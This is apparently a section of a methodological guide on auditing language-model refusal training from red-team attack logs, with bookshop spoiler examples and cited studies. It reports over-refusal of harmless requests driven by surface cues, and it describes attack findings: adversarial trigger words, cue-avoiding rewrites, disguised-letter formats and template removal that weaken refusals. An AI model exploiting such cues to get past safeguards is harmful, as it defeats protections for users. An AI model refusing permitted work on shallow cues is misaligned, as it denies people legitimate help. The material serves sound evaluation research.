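Published analyses sometimes omit failed prompts. *PersonaTeaming* (2025), which gives an automated attacker personas such as a political strategist, lists the most characteristic keywords of each method's successful prompts. Without personas, the keywords mostly concern historical scenarios. This fairly describes what the attacker wrote, but it doesn't show that historical scenarios work better than other prompts, because the failed prompts may contain them just as often.

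Equal success rates can mislead too. Suppose the assistant guards the endings of mysteries more closely than those of romances, and the 1,000 prompts divide like this:

| | Mysteries | Romances | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks the assistant first | 60 of 600 (10%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Does not | 5 of 100 (5%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

*Illustrative numbers, with the same totals as before.*

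Within each kind of book, requests that include "thanks" succeed more often than those that don't. The totals don't show this because the attacker mostly said thanks when asking about mysteries, and those requests usually fail. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

The opposite error, in which a feature looks important only because of the group it belongs to, is a familiar problem in the study of political language. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) gives the example of national parks. Mentions of parks help predict a speaker's party, but only because some states have much more public land than others. The paper corrects for this by subtracting each group's average from both the feature and the outcome, giving rare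 groups extra weight, and then looking for features that predict what remains.

They tested it on summaries of bills in the US Congress, arranged into two sets with known differences. When the relevant subjects were rarest, the method's hypotheses scored 0.73 out of 1 for similarity to the true differences. The same procedure without the groups scored 0.39, and asking a language model directly scored less than 0.1. The method assumes that a feature works in the same direction in every group. If thanks helped with romances and hurt with mysteries, the auditor would need a model that estimates a separate effect for each.

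The obvious ways to group prompts in an attack log are by the topic assigned to the attacker and by the stage of its training. If the attacker adopted a new phrase in the same week that it moved to easier topics, comparing prompts within a topic would show that the phrase didn't make the attacks more successful.

### Ways to name a feature

The simplest method is to count words. A common measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and an outcome occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

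PMI(word, success) = log [P(word, success) / (P(word) × P(success))].

For the thanks in the first table, this is log [0.16 / (0.8 × 0.2)] = log 1 = 0, which correctly indicates no association. But the measure is unreliable for rare words. A word that occurs once in the log, in a prompt that happened to succeed, gets log 5, the highest score possible when 20% of prompts succeed. Analysts therefore add a constant to every count or give more weight to frequent words. Counting takes little compute and anyone can repeat it, but it misses features that have no fixed vocabulary. For example, an attacker can cast the assistant as a teacher in hundreds of ways without using the word "teacher".

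Clustering avoids the dependence on exact words. It converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups prompts whose embeddings are similar. But the groups tend to reflect mainly what the texts are about. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) clustered 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems and got groups about time, money and counting objects. An embedding model instructed to represent the style of reasoning produced much the same groups. In the bookshop example, clustering would probably group the prompts by novel, but the auditor wants to know how the attacker asked.

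Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a similar difficulty in *Chunky Post-Training* when they tried to trace odd behavior to training data, because embeddings of whole queries mixed up meaning and syntax. They got much better results when they had a language model write ten short descriptions of each query, such as a remark on its tone or format, and clustered the descriptions instead of the queries.

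A third approach is to give a language model samples of successful and failed prompts, ask how they differ, and keep the proposed differences that best separate the two sets. The results are readable sentences and can describe anything the model detects, but they depend on which samples it was given. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with artificial patterns, such as Croatian full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. A language model found the patterns in some orderings and missed them in others. The study mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Current models are far more capable and may be more consistent.

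Knowing the answer can influence language models too. When Murray and colleagues showed one model both a faulty reply and the rule it broke, the model tended to restate the rule, with descriptions like "didn't follow instructions". They got more informative descriptions by having one model describe the reply without seeing the rule and a second model choose which descriptions explained the fault. An auditor can do the same with prompts, by having a model describe each one without telling it whether the attack worked.

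The fourth method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a language model's internal activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of the features correspond to recognizable concepts. The auditor runs every prompt through a "reader" model, which need not be the target, and records which features become active. Simple arithmetic then compares how often each feature occurs in successes and failures, and a language model only has to name the features that differ. In Jiang and colleagues' comparisons of different models' replies, this method found larger differences than language models alone did, at between an eighth and a half of the cost. *Position* (2025), which argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, reports that a related method also produced better hypotheses than prompting, topic models or counts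 of word sequences.

The feature names need checking. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual test, in which a language model reads only the name and predicts where in a new text the feature will be active. A high correlation between predicted and real activity means the name is accurate. If a feature named "politeness" actually responds to the word "please", the model would wrongly predict activity in polite sentences that don't contain the word.

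A sparse autoencoder can find only the features it has learned, and a public one may lack those that matter most here. Jiang and colleagues used one with 65,536 features, of which only 61,521 came with descriptions. They suggest that the rest lack descriptions because the developer, Goodfire, had removed many harmful features, which an auditor of refusals might need.

The same study gives an example of a useful candidate feature. In 10,000 training examples for Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published its data, Jiang and colleagues found that features for mathematics and lists in the prompt tended to occur with a feature for hope in the reply. Many replies to mathematics problems ended with "I hope it is correct". The researchers then wrote new prompts and found that the finished model used the phrase mostly when a problem had several parts and mentioned a character. Some programming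 questions of that form also triggered the phrase.

Some failures have no cue that anyone can name. Murray and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts. It never did so when the question began with "Can" or "Would", or when the sum was in parentheses. The researchers tried dozens of rewordings and saw no clear pattern. An auditor who finds such a failure should record it as unexplained instead of attributing it to the most plausible cue.

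### Searching over categories of prompts

All these methods look for features in prompts that already exist. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, instead search over the features directly. They use categories, which are descriptions such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." Each sentence is one attribute. They wanted to find ordinary requests that lead a model to break one of twelve principles, for example that it should not be sexist or encourage illegal behavior.

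They collected 1.4 million queries from public datasets and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to list ten attributes of each. They used these data to train one model to write realistic categories and another to write queries that fit a given category. To score a category, they generated 16 queries, sent them to the target, and averaged a reward model's scores for the replies.

The researchers then search in two ways. Category-level reinforcement learning trains the category writer to produce high-scoring categories. The model that writes the queries stays fixed, so the queries remain realistic. Query-category iteration, which involves no training, keeps the five highest-scoring queries found so far, asks Claude which attributes they share, and then tries different subsets of those attributes alongside random categories.

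Reinforcement learning and iteration both found worse behavior than random sampling did with the same number of queries (102,400). For the principle about illegal behavior, the best random category scored −2.3 against Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 3.2 for reinforcement learning and 1.6 for iteration. The scale has no natural unit, so the scores are only useful for ranking the methods. Reinforcement learning usually scored slightly higher than iteration, but its categories were narrower because it kept adding attributes, sometimes more than ten.

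The best categories often combine several attributes. In one such category, requests in Russian for a set number of disadvantages of Paris, based on tourists' complaints, Claude 3.5 Haiku portrayed migrants as a problem in 29% of its replies. The researchers changed one attribute at a time, for example by using another language, another city or local residents' complaints, and every change they tried lowered the rate. Rahn and colleagues also note that questions about the future of technology were far more likely to elicit claims of AI supremacy when they were in Chinese and asked for a list. A method that scores features one at a time could rank each part of such a combination too low to notice.

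Murray and colleagues adapted the idea to look for replies that would be normal in another context, including refusals of harmless requests. Their tool, SURF, writes each new prompt from up to five attributes and keeps a store of the prompts with the worst replies. An attribute's chance of being used again is proportional to

w(a) = Σ s_j,

where the sum runs over the stored prompts that have attribute a, and s_j is the severity of the failure, from 0 to 100. For four of the six commercial models tested, all 75 of the final prompts drew an unwarranted refusal. For Claude Opus 4.5 only 1% did. These are the best finds of a search, so they say little about how often ordinary users meet such refusals.

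One discovery was that Tülu 3 refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13. A keyword search of its training data found several refusals to give technical details of that phone. The developers presumably meant to teach the model to protect confidential information, but it learned to react to the product's name. The name is a surface cue of the kind an audit looks for, although here it causes over-refusal. An auditor looking for harmful requests that the model fails to refuse could use the same method but change what the judge scores.

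SURF and query-category iteration are useful for finding failures but less so for explaining them, because they choose attributes from the highest-scoring prompts. SURF weights an attribute by its total successes, without dividing by the number of times it was tried. After the first round, an attribute that did well early by chance appears in more prompts and so has more chances to enter the store, much like the attacker's thanks in the first table. The auditor can correct for this by logging every prompt the search generates, including discarded ones, and calculating success rates from the full log.

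### Discovering on one half and testing on the other

Any of these methods can produce hundreds of candidates, and some will seem to predict attack success by chance. Suppose an auditor tests 200 features at the usual 5% threshold, and none is related to success. About 10 will pass anyway (200 × 0.05). If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%.

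One solution is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/200 = 0.00025 and keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. But this requires knowing how many features were considered. If a language model read the whole log and proposed the 20 best features it found, we can't tell how many others it considered.

The auditor can instead divide the log in two before anyone reads it, look for features in the first half, and test them in the second. Suppose that 10 of the 200 features are associated with success, and that a test on half the log detects a real association 80% of the time. The first half then yields 8 real features and about 9.5 false ones (5% of the other 190), so more than half of the list is wrong. When the auditor tests these features on the second half, about 6.4 real ones and 0.5 false ones pass. The list is now more than 90% correct, but it is missing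 three or four of the ten real features.

The second test depends on keeping the halves separate. The auditor must fix each feature's name and the rule for recognizing it before opening the second half, and whoever labels the prompts there should not know which succeeded. Attack logs also contain repetition. If a collapsed attacker produced 300 nearly identical prompts, a random split would put about 150 in each half, and a coincidence in the first half would reappear in the second. It is safer to keep near-duplicates in the same half, or to discover features in one training run and test them in another.

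The halves also need to be large enough. In a half with 500 prompts and a 20% success rate, a feature present in 50 prompts has to change the success rate by about 12 percentage points to stand out from chance, so rare features may need new prompts. These are easy to get in a category search, since the model that wrote the original queries can write more. Category searches also need them because 102,400 queries, at 16 per category, are enough to score 6,400 categories, and the highest of that many noisy averages is likely to be partly luck.

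*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends that researchers who generate many hypotheses use statistical tests designed for testing many at once. Some comparisons of discovery methods, such as the one in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), count the significant hypotheses each method produces. Without a correction for multiple testing, a method could raise its count simply by testing more hypotheses.

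A feature that passes on both halves is still only associated with success, and finding out whether it causes the failures requires controlled rewriting.

### A precedent from 2019

The idea of using successful attacks to infer what training taught a model is older than refusal-trained chatbots. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) applied it to natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). If the premise is that a man is playing a guitar on stage, "A man is playing an instrument" is an entailment and "A man is asleep" is a contradiction.

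The researchers looked for a single word that would cause errors when placed before any hypothesis. They began with "the" and used the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would affect the output, to estimate which replacement would most increase the probability of a chosen wrong answer. They tried the 40 most promising words on a batch of examples, kept the best, and repeated the process. They used two models for the search and tested the result on a third, which represents words differently.

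All three models classified about 90% of the entailment examples correctly. Adding "nobody" to the front of the hypothesis reduced accuracy to between 0.03% and 0.5%, and one model labeled 99.4% of the examples as contradictions. "Never", "sad", "scared" and "championship" each reduced accuracy to about 1.5% or less. Neutral examples were nearly as vulnerable, with average drops of 64 to 81 percentage points depending on the model. For contradictions, the drops were only 8 to 19 points.

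These figures overstate the errors somewhat, because the study scored edited examples against their original labels. Putting "nobody" in front of a sentence makes it ungrammatical but arguably also negates it. If a premise doesn't mention anyone's mood, a hypothesis that contains "sad" may be neutral. An auditor of refusals has the same problem when rewording a request also changes what the user is asking for.

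The stronger evidence came from the training data. Earlier research had shown that some words in the dataset's hypotheses were associated with particular labels, regardless of the premise. Wallace and colleagues ranked every word by its PMI with each label and looked up the words their search had found. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction of any word in the dataset. All ten words listed for causing contradiction errors were in the top 3%, as were eight of the ten for neutral, but only four of the ten for entailment were.

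They then reversed the procedure, skipping the search and placing words with the highest PMI for contradiction in front of entailment examples. "No" reduced one model's accuracy to 2.3%, and "tv" reduced it to 1.5%. "Tv" does not negate anything, so its effect is harder to attribute to a real change in meaning. The search had used the model's errors to find a pattern in the data, and that pattern now predicted new errors. A similar result would be about the best one could hope for from an audit of refusal training.

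The results were less clear when *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (Xu, Broda and colleagues, 2022) repeated both steps on a model that identifies unfair clauses in online terms of service. A searched sequence of eight word pieces reduced the model's accuracy on unfair clauses from 80% to 17%, while eight words with high PMI reduced it only to about 76%. Words chosen with a version of PMI that favors frequent words reduced it to around 60%, which still explained only part of the weakness. The dataset was small and had nine fair clauses for every unfair one, which may have made both the search and the statistics less reliable.

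### What the triggers could not reveal

The 2019 study itself found limits to the method, including one in reading comprehension, where a model answers a question by selecting a phrase from a paragraph. The researchers inserted a false answer into every paragraph and searched for surrounding words that would make the model choose it. They also tried words associated in the training data with answers to that type of question, such as "because" for "why" questions.

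| Words around the false answer | Why | Who | When | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 13.8% | 28.6% | 16.9% |
| Chosen by word statistics (best of 20) | 0.0% | 25.5% | 29.1% | 19.9% |
| Found by the search | 31.6% | 34.4% | 39.4% | 42.9% |

*How often one model chose the false answer, by type of question, in Wallace and colleagues.*

Word statistics helped noticeably only for "who" questions. Some of the words the search selected never appear near such answers in the training data. Word order also mattered. Shuffling the words surrounding the answer reduced the success rate for "why" questions from 31.6% to an average of 1.7%, a drop that counts of individual words cannot explain.

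A further test gave a partial explanation. The researchers cut each question down to its first word, so that "When was the battle?" became "When?". The model then chose the false answer every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96% of the time for "why". It evidently relied heavily on whether a phrase looked like the right type of answer. A list of suspicious words would miss this, because it depends on how the phrase relates to the question.

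The other limit is that the search could only try fixed words placed in front of every hypothesis. Models for natural language inference were known to favor entailment when the premise and hypothesis share many words, even if their meanings differ. The triggers did not reveal this bias. A fixed word cannot make each hypothesis more similar to its own premise, and Wallace and colleagues suspect that this is why their triggers rarely produced false entailments. This would also fit the weaker match between the entailment triggers and the word statistics, though they did not test the explanation directly.

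The models had a serious weakness on contradictions that the search had no means of exploiting, so someone who knew only the trigger results might have concluded that they were fairly reliable there. The form of a search determines which features it can find, so a failure to find others is not evidence that they don't exist.

Attackers that write whole prompts have much more freedom, but they also have limits. An attacker that sends a single message cannot find failures that appear only in long conversations. Rahn and colleagues search categories drawn from public chat logs, so their search is unlikely to turn up a form of request that hardly anyone has used. Murray and colleagues also used single messages, mostly without the standing instructions that companies add to their products. When they added Anthropic's published instructions for its Claude models, the failures became much less frequent.

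The naming method imposes a second limit. Suppose the bookshop assistant reveals an ending whenever a question repeats a sentence from the shop's own description of the novel. An attacker with access to those descriptions could learn to exploit this, and its successes would fill the log. But each novel has a different description, so the successful prompts would share no telling word, and a sparse autoencoder would be unlikely to have a feature for the repetition. To find the cause, the auditor would have to think of comparing each prompt with the shop's descriptions.

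## Testing a candidate feature by controlled rewriting

Controlled rewriting tests whether a candidate feature causes attacks to succeed. The auditor changes the feature in a prompt, keeps the meaning the same, and checks whether the target behaves differently. In the bookshop example, the auditor would take a spoiler request that contains "ending" and ask for the same information without that word.

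If the assistant refuses the first version and answers the second, the word affects its decision. The pair doesn't show how much the word matters compared with what the customer is asking for, so the auditor also needs to test harmless requests.

### Four versions of each request

The auditor takes a harmful and a harmless request on the same subject and writes each with and without the cue.

| | With "ending" | Without it |
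|---|---|---|
| Harmful | "Describe the novel's ending": 96% | "Describe the novel's last chapter": 60% |
| Harmless | "Does the ending differ between editions?": 40% | "Does the last chapter differ between editions?": 4% |

*Illustrative refusal rates, each for many requests like the example.*

The cue effect is the average difference between the columns, and the intent effect is the average difference between the rows:

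cue effect = [(96 − 60) + (40 − 4)] / 2 = 36 points

intent effect = [(96 − 40) + (60 − 4)] / 2 = 56 points.

The assistant therefore responds more to what the customer wants than to the word "ending", so this cue alone would not make it shallow in input. The attack log would give a worse impression, because an attacker that avoids the word gets a spoiler 40% of the time instead of 4%, and the log would not show that the assistant still recognizes most spoiler requests without it.

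Here the cue has the same effect on harmful and harmless requests. When the effects differ, the average can mislead, and the auditor should report them separately. They often differ because a refusal rate can't exceed 100%. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compares four groups of existing prompts. One model refused every harmful prompt, with or without alarming words, but it refused 59% of harmless prompts with such words and 8% of those without. The harmful prompts alone would suggest that vocabulary had no effect. A model that refused less often rejected 66% of harmful prompts with alarming words and 59% of those without. The prompts with alarming words weren't rewrites of the ones without, so the groups may also have differed in subject.

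Testing only harmful requests can hide an even larger problem. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, first in plain text and then in an attack format that disguises the letters. In plain text, Llama 3.1 refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. In the attack format, it refused 99% of both. Qwen2.5 refused 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones in that format, so it could still tell many of them apart, but it would score slightly below Llama on a test with only harmful requests.

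Zhang and colleagues added a version that kept the attack's instructions but left the request undisguised. Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests in this version, so the instructions caused most of its mistaken refusals. Qwen refused only 12%, so the disguise was responsible for its mistaken refusals. An auditor can use the same method to separate the effects of a cue's different parts.

Good harmless versions take some care to write. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes pairs of requests that name the same event or institution and differ only in the requested act, such as explaining it or writing propaganda about it. It also puts alarming words in harmless contexts, such as "shoot" in a competitive game or "liquidate assets" in venture capital.

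### Counting changed decisions

Because the auditor sends each request both with and without the cue, the auditor can count the requests on which the target changes its decision. Suppose removing the cue changes five decisions out of 100, all from refusal to compliance. If the cue had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and the chance of all five going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. With seven such changes, it would be under 2%. This calculation is McNemar's test, which assumes that the requests are independent, so near-duplicate requests from a collapsed attacker should count as one.

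The auditor also has to resend the original prompts. Suppose each attack in a set works half the time, and the auditor selects the ones that succeeded in the log. If they are sent again unchanged, about half will fail. An auditor who compared rewritten versions with the logged successes would mistake this drop for an effect of the rewriting. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) uses new samples to guard against such errors. The researchers rewrote 265 requests for usable help into requests on the same topics whose answers nobody could use, and drew four new replies to each. The models complied all four times with 263 of the rewritten requests.

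The judge scoring the replies should read them to the end. In *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), attaching an irrelevant image to plainly worded harmful requests stopped a model from answering ten of them. Without the image, the model had refused those ten in the first sentence and then supplied the forbidden content. A judge that read only the opening would have recorded no change. The image did not have this effect on requests formatted as code, so a cue is worth testing in more than one format.

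### Rewriting twice

Auditors need hundreds of rewrites, so they will usually ask a language model to write them. Even if told to change only one feature, the model may also correct spelling, soften the tone or shorten a sentence. Any of these changes could affect refusal.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) address the same problem in reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. They rewrite each text twice, once to remove the feature and once to put it back, and compare the two rewrites. Both have been through the rewriter, so both should contain any unintended changes it makes.

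Applied to refusal, let R(x) be the target's refusal rate on a prompt x that contains the cue, x⁻ the rewrite without it, and x⁻⁺ the rewrite of x⁻ that restores it. The two estimates are

single rewrite: R(x) − R(x⁻)

double rewrite: R(x⁻⁺) − R(x⁻).

For prompts that start without the cue, the auditor adds it and then removes it. Averaging over all the prompts gives the cue effect.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a feature whose true effect on a reward model's score should be about zero: whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. GPT-4o, which did the rewriting, corrected the typos without being asked. One review scored −7.6 in its original form, −5.6 after GPT-4o made it begin with a consonant, and −5.6 after GPT-4o restored the vowel. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect is therefore −2, and the double-rewrite estimate is 0.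 Over the whole set, the error of the single-rewrite estimate grew as more typos were added, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

Something similar could happen in the bookshop. Suppose the 40% in the table comes from harmless requests that the auditor rewrote twice, and that the assistant had refused 50% of them in their original, untidy wording. With a single rewrite, the auditor would estimate the cue effect for harmless requests at 46 points (50 − 4), but ten of those points would come from the tidying.

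The method assumes, first, that rewriting has the same side effects whether it adds or removes the feature. This would fail if the rewriter became vaguer whenever it deleted "ending" and more specific whenever it restored the word. The method also assumes that these side effects change the score by the same amount with or without the feature. This can't be exactly true of refusal rates near 0 or 100%, which have no room to move further. When this second assumption fails, the double rewrite still compares prompts with the same side effects, but it measures the feature's effect on rewritten prompts, which may differ from its effect on the attacker's original prompts.

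Rewriting twice also doesn't guarantee that the request stays the same. A rewriter with refusal training may weaken a harmful request on the first pass. The second version would inherit the change, so it wouldn't bias the comparison, but the auditor would no longer be testing a harmful request. Someone who doesn't know the target's replies should therefore check that both versions ask for the same thing and that the policy still forbids it.

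Some edits change the request by design. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) reports how eight models responded to edits of 116 prompts. The largest effect came from turning requests to do something into questions about whether it would be acceptable, which raised refusal from 52% to 88%. This effect is as large as the cue effect in the bookshop, but judging an action is a different task from performing it, so it isn't a cue effect. Xue and colleagues rewrote prompts to be less and less like their training data, which raises a milder version of this problem. The first of their three levels changed mainly the wording, but the third also dropped some of the objects and events in the request. An auditor can attribute a change in refusal to wording only at the first level.

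### Alarming vocabulary

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analyzed 2,390 requests by students defending computer systems in a supervised competition, and the replies from three models released in 2024. The models refused 30.5% of the requests containing a term associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others.

The researchers compared different requests here, and students who use such terms may also ask for riskier things, which could have widened the gap. The refusal detector could have widened it too, because it searched for phrases such as "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware might well contain. In a check of 200 replies, it labeled 50% as refusals, while human annotators labeled 35%.

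The terms also account for few of the refusals. The published rates imply that only about 120 requests contained one, and these requests made up roughly one in eight refusals. A classifier given only whether a request contained such a term or a statement of authorization predicted refusals barely better than chance (0.57 against 0.5), while one that used embeddings of the whole request scored 0.83. The models were evidently reacting to something broader than particular words.

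Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, made a closer comparison by keeping the sensitive words and changing the intent. They had GPT-4o write a harmless request around the sensitive words in each of 150 harmful prompts. They then tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that had received standard reinforcement learning for safety. The model responded safely to 98.67% of the harmful prompts but failed to help properly with 94.67% of the harmless ones.

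These are the two versions with the cue. Without the two versions that lack it, we can't tell how much of the over-refusal the cue caused, because a model that refused almost everything would produce the same result. This model still solved 92% of mathematics problems in one set, so it did not refuse everything, but mathematics problems differ from the harmless prompts in much more than a few words. The standard for harmless prompts was also strict, since an answer with an unnecessary warning counted as a failure.

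To choose the sensitive words, Liu and colleagues calculated a token sensitivity score (a token is a word or part of one). They start with a refusal that the model has written, hide one token of the prompt, and measure how the probability of the refusal changes:

TSS(i) = | average over t of [log P(yₜ | prompt with token i hidden) − log P(yₜ | full prompt)] |,

where the yₜ are the tokens of the refusal, each predicted from the prompt and the text before it. They repeat this under three kinds of chat formatting and average the scores. As an invented example, if hiding "ending" lowers the average log probability from −0.1 to −0.9, the score is 0.8, and each token of the refusal has become about 2.2 times less likely.

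A word can score high because it conveys real harm, so a high score doesn't show that the word is a surface cue. For example, hiding "poison" in a request for help with poisoning a neighbor would probably change the score a lot, as it should. The calculation also keeps the chain of thought that the model wrote before the word was hidden, which may already name the danger. Liu and colleagues treat the high-scoring words only as candidates. In one comparison, adding harmless training examples built around those words reduced average over-refusal from 48.7% to 28.0%, while examples built around randomly chosen words reduced it to 35.3%. Much of the benefit therefore didn't depend on choosing high-scoring words.

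None of these comparisons shows that refusal training created the sensitivity. Kim and Kim provide better evidence of this because they kept the training prompts the same and varied only the replies. When they moved the stock refusal from the beginning of the reply to the middle or end, Llama's compliance with harmless look-alikes rose from 39% to 58% or 60%, compared with 71% without it. When they replaced it with "Thank you for asking!", compliance was 44%, so a fixed opening caused most of the drop from 71% even when it contained no refusal. Using fifteen different refusal phrases instead of one raised compliance to 55%.

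Kim and Kim also removed words from harmless prompts and measured how the model's uncertainty about its first word changed. They sorted the most influential words by hand for 79 prompts. In the model trained with stock refusals, those words were merely alarming in 61% of cases, irrelevant in 30% and important to the meaning in 9%. In the model trained on explanations alone, they were important to the meaning in 99% of cases. The sorting involves judgment, but a few doubtful cases could not explain such a large difference.

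### Templates and opening words

Format can also be a cue. A chat template is the set of markers and standing instructions that surrounds a user's message, and safety training normally includes it in every example. When Liu and colleagues removed the template after supervised safety training, the share of safe responses to one set of harmful prompts fell from 99% to 78%. Across three sets, removing the template lowered the share by an average of 12.8 points after the training, compared with 1.2 points before it.

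The results for Qwen3-4B show why the template's effect must also be measured before training. After reinforcement learning for safety, the model lost an average of 13.5 points without the template, but it had already lost 13.8 points before Liu and colleagues trained it. Without the earlier figure, the later one would look like more evidence of a learned shortcut. Their training did not cause the weakness, although the developer's earlier training may have. The study also reports no refusal rates for harmless prompts without the template, so we can't tell whether removing it made the models worse at recognizing harm or just less likely to refuse anything.

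Liu and colleagues believe that models learn to rely first on the template shortcut and then on the keyword shortcut. In the first 40 steps of a reinforcement learning run, the reward rose quickly, over-refusal increased, and the gap between results with and without the template widened. From step 40 to step 100, the gap narrowed while over-refusal continued to rise. After step 100, learning slowed because the reward was so close to its maximum that there was little left to correct. Their explanation of the shift is plausible, but over-refusal would also rise if the model were becoming more cautious about everything, and none of the curves measures the effect of keywords directly.

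A model can also come to rely more on one cue as it relies less on another. Harmless examples with sensitive words cut average over-refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model from 74% to 29%, but when Liu and colleagues used them without a separate step to reduce reliance on the template, the template gap grew from 6.5 to 12.9 points. After a repair, an auditor should retest the cues that seemed unimportant before.

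In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) traced a cue from the training data to the model's behavior. They studied LLaVA-1.5, an older model that answers questions about images, and a widely used dataset for making such models safer. More than 80% of the harmless questions in the dataset begin with one common question word, and only harmful requests begin with "Share". The researchers rewrote harmful requests to begin with the question word and harmless ones to begin with "Share".

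| Requests | Refused before safety training | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, original | 5.7% | 99.8% |
| Harmful, beginning with the question word | 3.6% | 70.1% |
| Harmless, original | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| Harmless, beginning with "Share" | 0.4% | 91.8% |

*Refusal rates of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 in Chen and colleagues, with one rewrite per request.*

After safety training, the model refused more of the harmless requests that began with "Share" than of the harmful ones that began with the question word. Before training, "Share" had no effect. Harmful requests paraphrased without the question word still failed, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the result. Hiding the question word made refusal more likely again.

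This provides most of what the audit's argument requires, since the researchers changed the cue, compared the model before and after training, and found the pattern in the data. The main gap is that they tested different words on harmful and harmless requests, so the table does not separate the effect of the cue from the effect of intent for either word. Their headline result, a rise in success rate from 0.2% to 55%, also needs careful interpretation because they allowed three rewrites per harmful request and counted any unsafe answer. The untrained model's rate rose from 64% to 90% under the same rule, partly because three attempts offer more chances than one.

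### When context is evidence

A stated profession or purpose is harder to classify than an opening word, because it can be real evidence of what someone intends. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) pairs a question about making fire without matches with a plan to destroy evidence of a crime. A model that treated this user like a camper asking the same question would be less safe. Calling every reaction to context shallow would therefore penalize good judgment.

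Bayes' rule shows how a claim should affect a model's estimate:

odds of harmful intent after the claim = odds before × P(claim | harmful) / P(claim | harmless).

Suppose one in ten people who ask a certain question intend harm, so the odds of harm are 1 to 9. If 30% of the harmless users mention a relevant profession and only 10% of the harmful ones do, the odds for someone who mentions it fall to 1 to 27, or a probability of about 4%. But if harmful users lie and 60% of them claim the profession, the odds rise to 2 to 9, or about 18%. In this invented example, a sensible model could become more or less willing to answer, depending on how many harmful users claim the profession.

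This complicates the other main finding of Campbell and colleagues. The models refused 21.8% of the students' requests that mentioned authorization, such as those saying the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned to associate such claims with attacks. All the students were authorized, but the models could not verify that, and suspicion might be reasonable if attackers often make the same claims.

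Campbell and colleagues also had a language model remove the mentions of authorization, and refusal fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is more direct evidence that claiming authorization caused refusals, but it has several weaknesses. The published rates imply around 130 requests, so the drop amounts to about ten refusals. The researchers describe rewriting "refused prompts", and if they rewrote only those, random variation could only have lowered the rate. In their example, the rewriter also expanded an abbreviation and changed the stated purpose. The study's highest refusal rate was 50%, for requests with both an attack term and an authorization claim, but it appears to rest on only about ten requests.

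*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found an effect in the same direction in four small models, which refused more harmless requests when an unverifiable claim of authority came before the request. The effect was much weaker in German than in French. It is hard to see why the language would matter so much if the models were weighing the claim as evidence.

An auditor can avoid judging how much weight a claim deserves by using requests that the assistant should refuse in every context. Suppose the bookshop's owner has decided that the assistant must never reveal a murderer's identity, whoever asks. A customer who claims to run a book club may be telling the truth and may have a good reason for asking, but under this policy neither matters. If the claim makes the assistant more likely to answer, it is a surface cue for this kind of request. The same behavior would be correct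 if the owner had decided to let book club hosts know the plot, so the auditor has to read the policy before labeling a feature as a cue.

The reverse test uses requests that the policy allows in every context. For example, a claim of authority should not make the assistant refuse to say how many pages a novel has.

The policy also determines when a model should ignore context. In the study of scientific misconduct, changing the stated goal of 13 requests from misleading people to improving a document lowered refusal only from 44.2% to 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests*, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 74.8% of requests when their stated purpose was to benefit others and 76.5% of the same requests when it was selfish. Such small differences are correct if the policy forbids the act whatever the goal, but they are a fault if the goal is supposed to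 matter.

Using requests that a policy always forbids answers the objection, but models may refuse nearly all of them, which leaves little room to observe a cue's effect. The auditor may need many more requests, or a finer measure such as the probability that the model assigns to a refusal. The result also may not carry over to borderline requests. A model could correctly ignore professions when the policy is absolute and still give them far too much weight elsewhere. To detect this, the auditor needs a policy that specifies how much context should count.

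### Over-refusal as a mirror test

A model that relies on a cue to decide when to refuse may answer harmful requests that lack the cue and refuse harmless requests that contain it. An attacker finds the first kind of error, and testing for the second can help confirm the attacker's finding. This test needs no harmful prompts and no judge of harmful content, so it avoids many of the errors that could have affected the attack log. In the bookshop, the attacker avoided the word "ending", and the assistant refused 40% of harmless questions about endings instead of 4%. Both results support the conclusion that the word triggers refusal.

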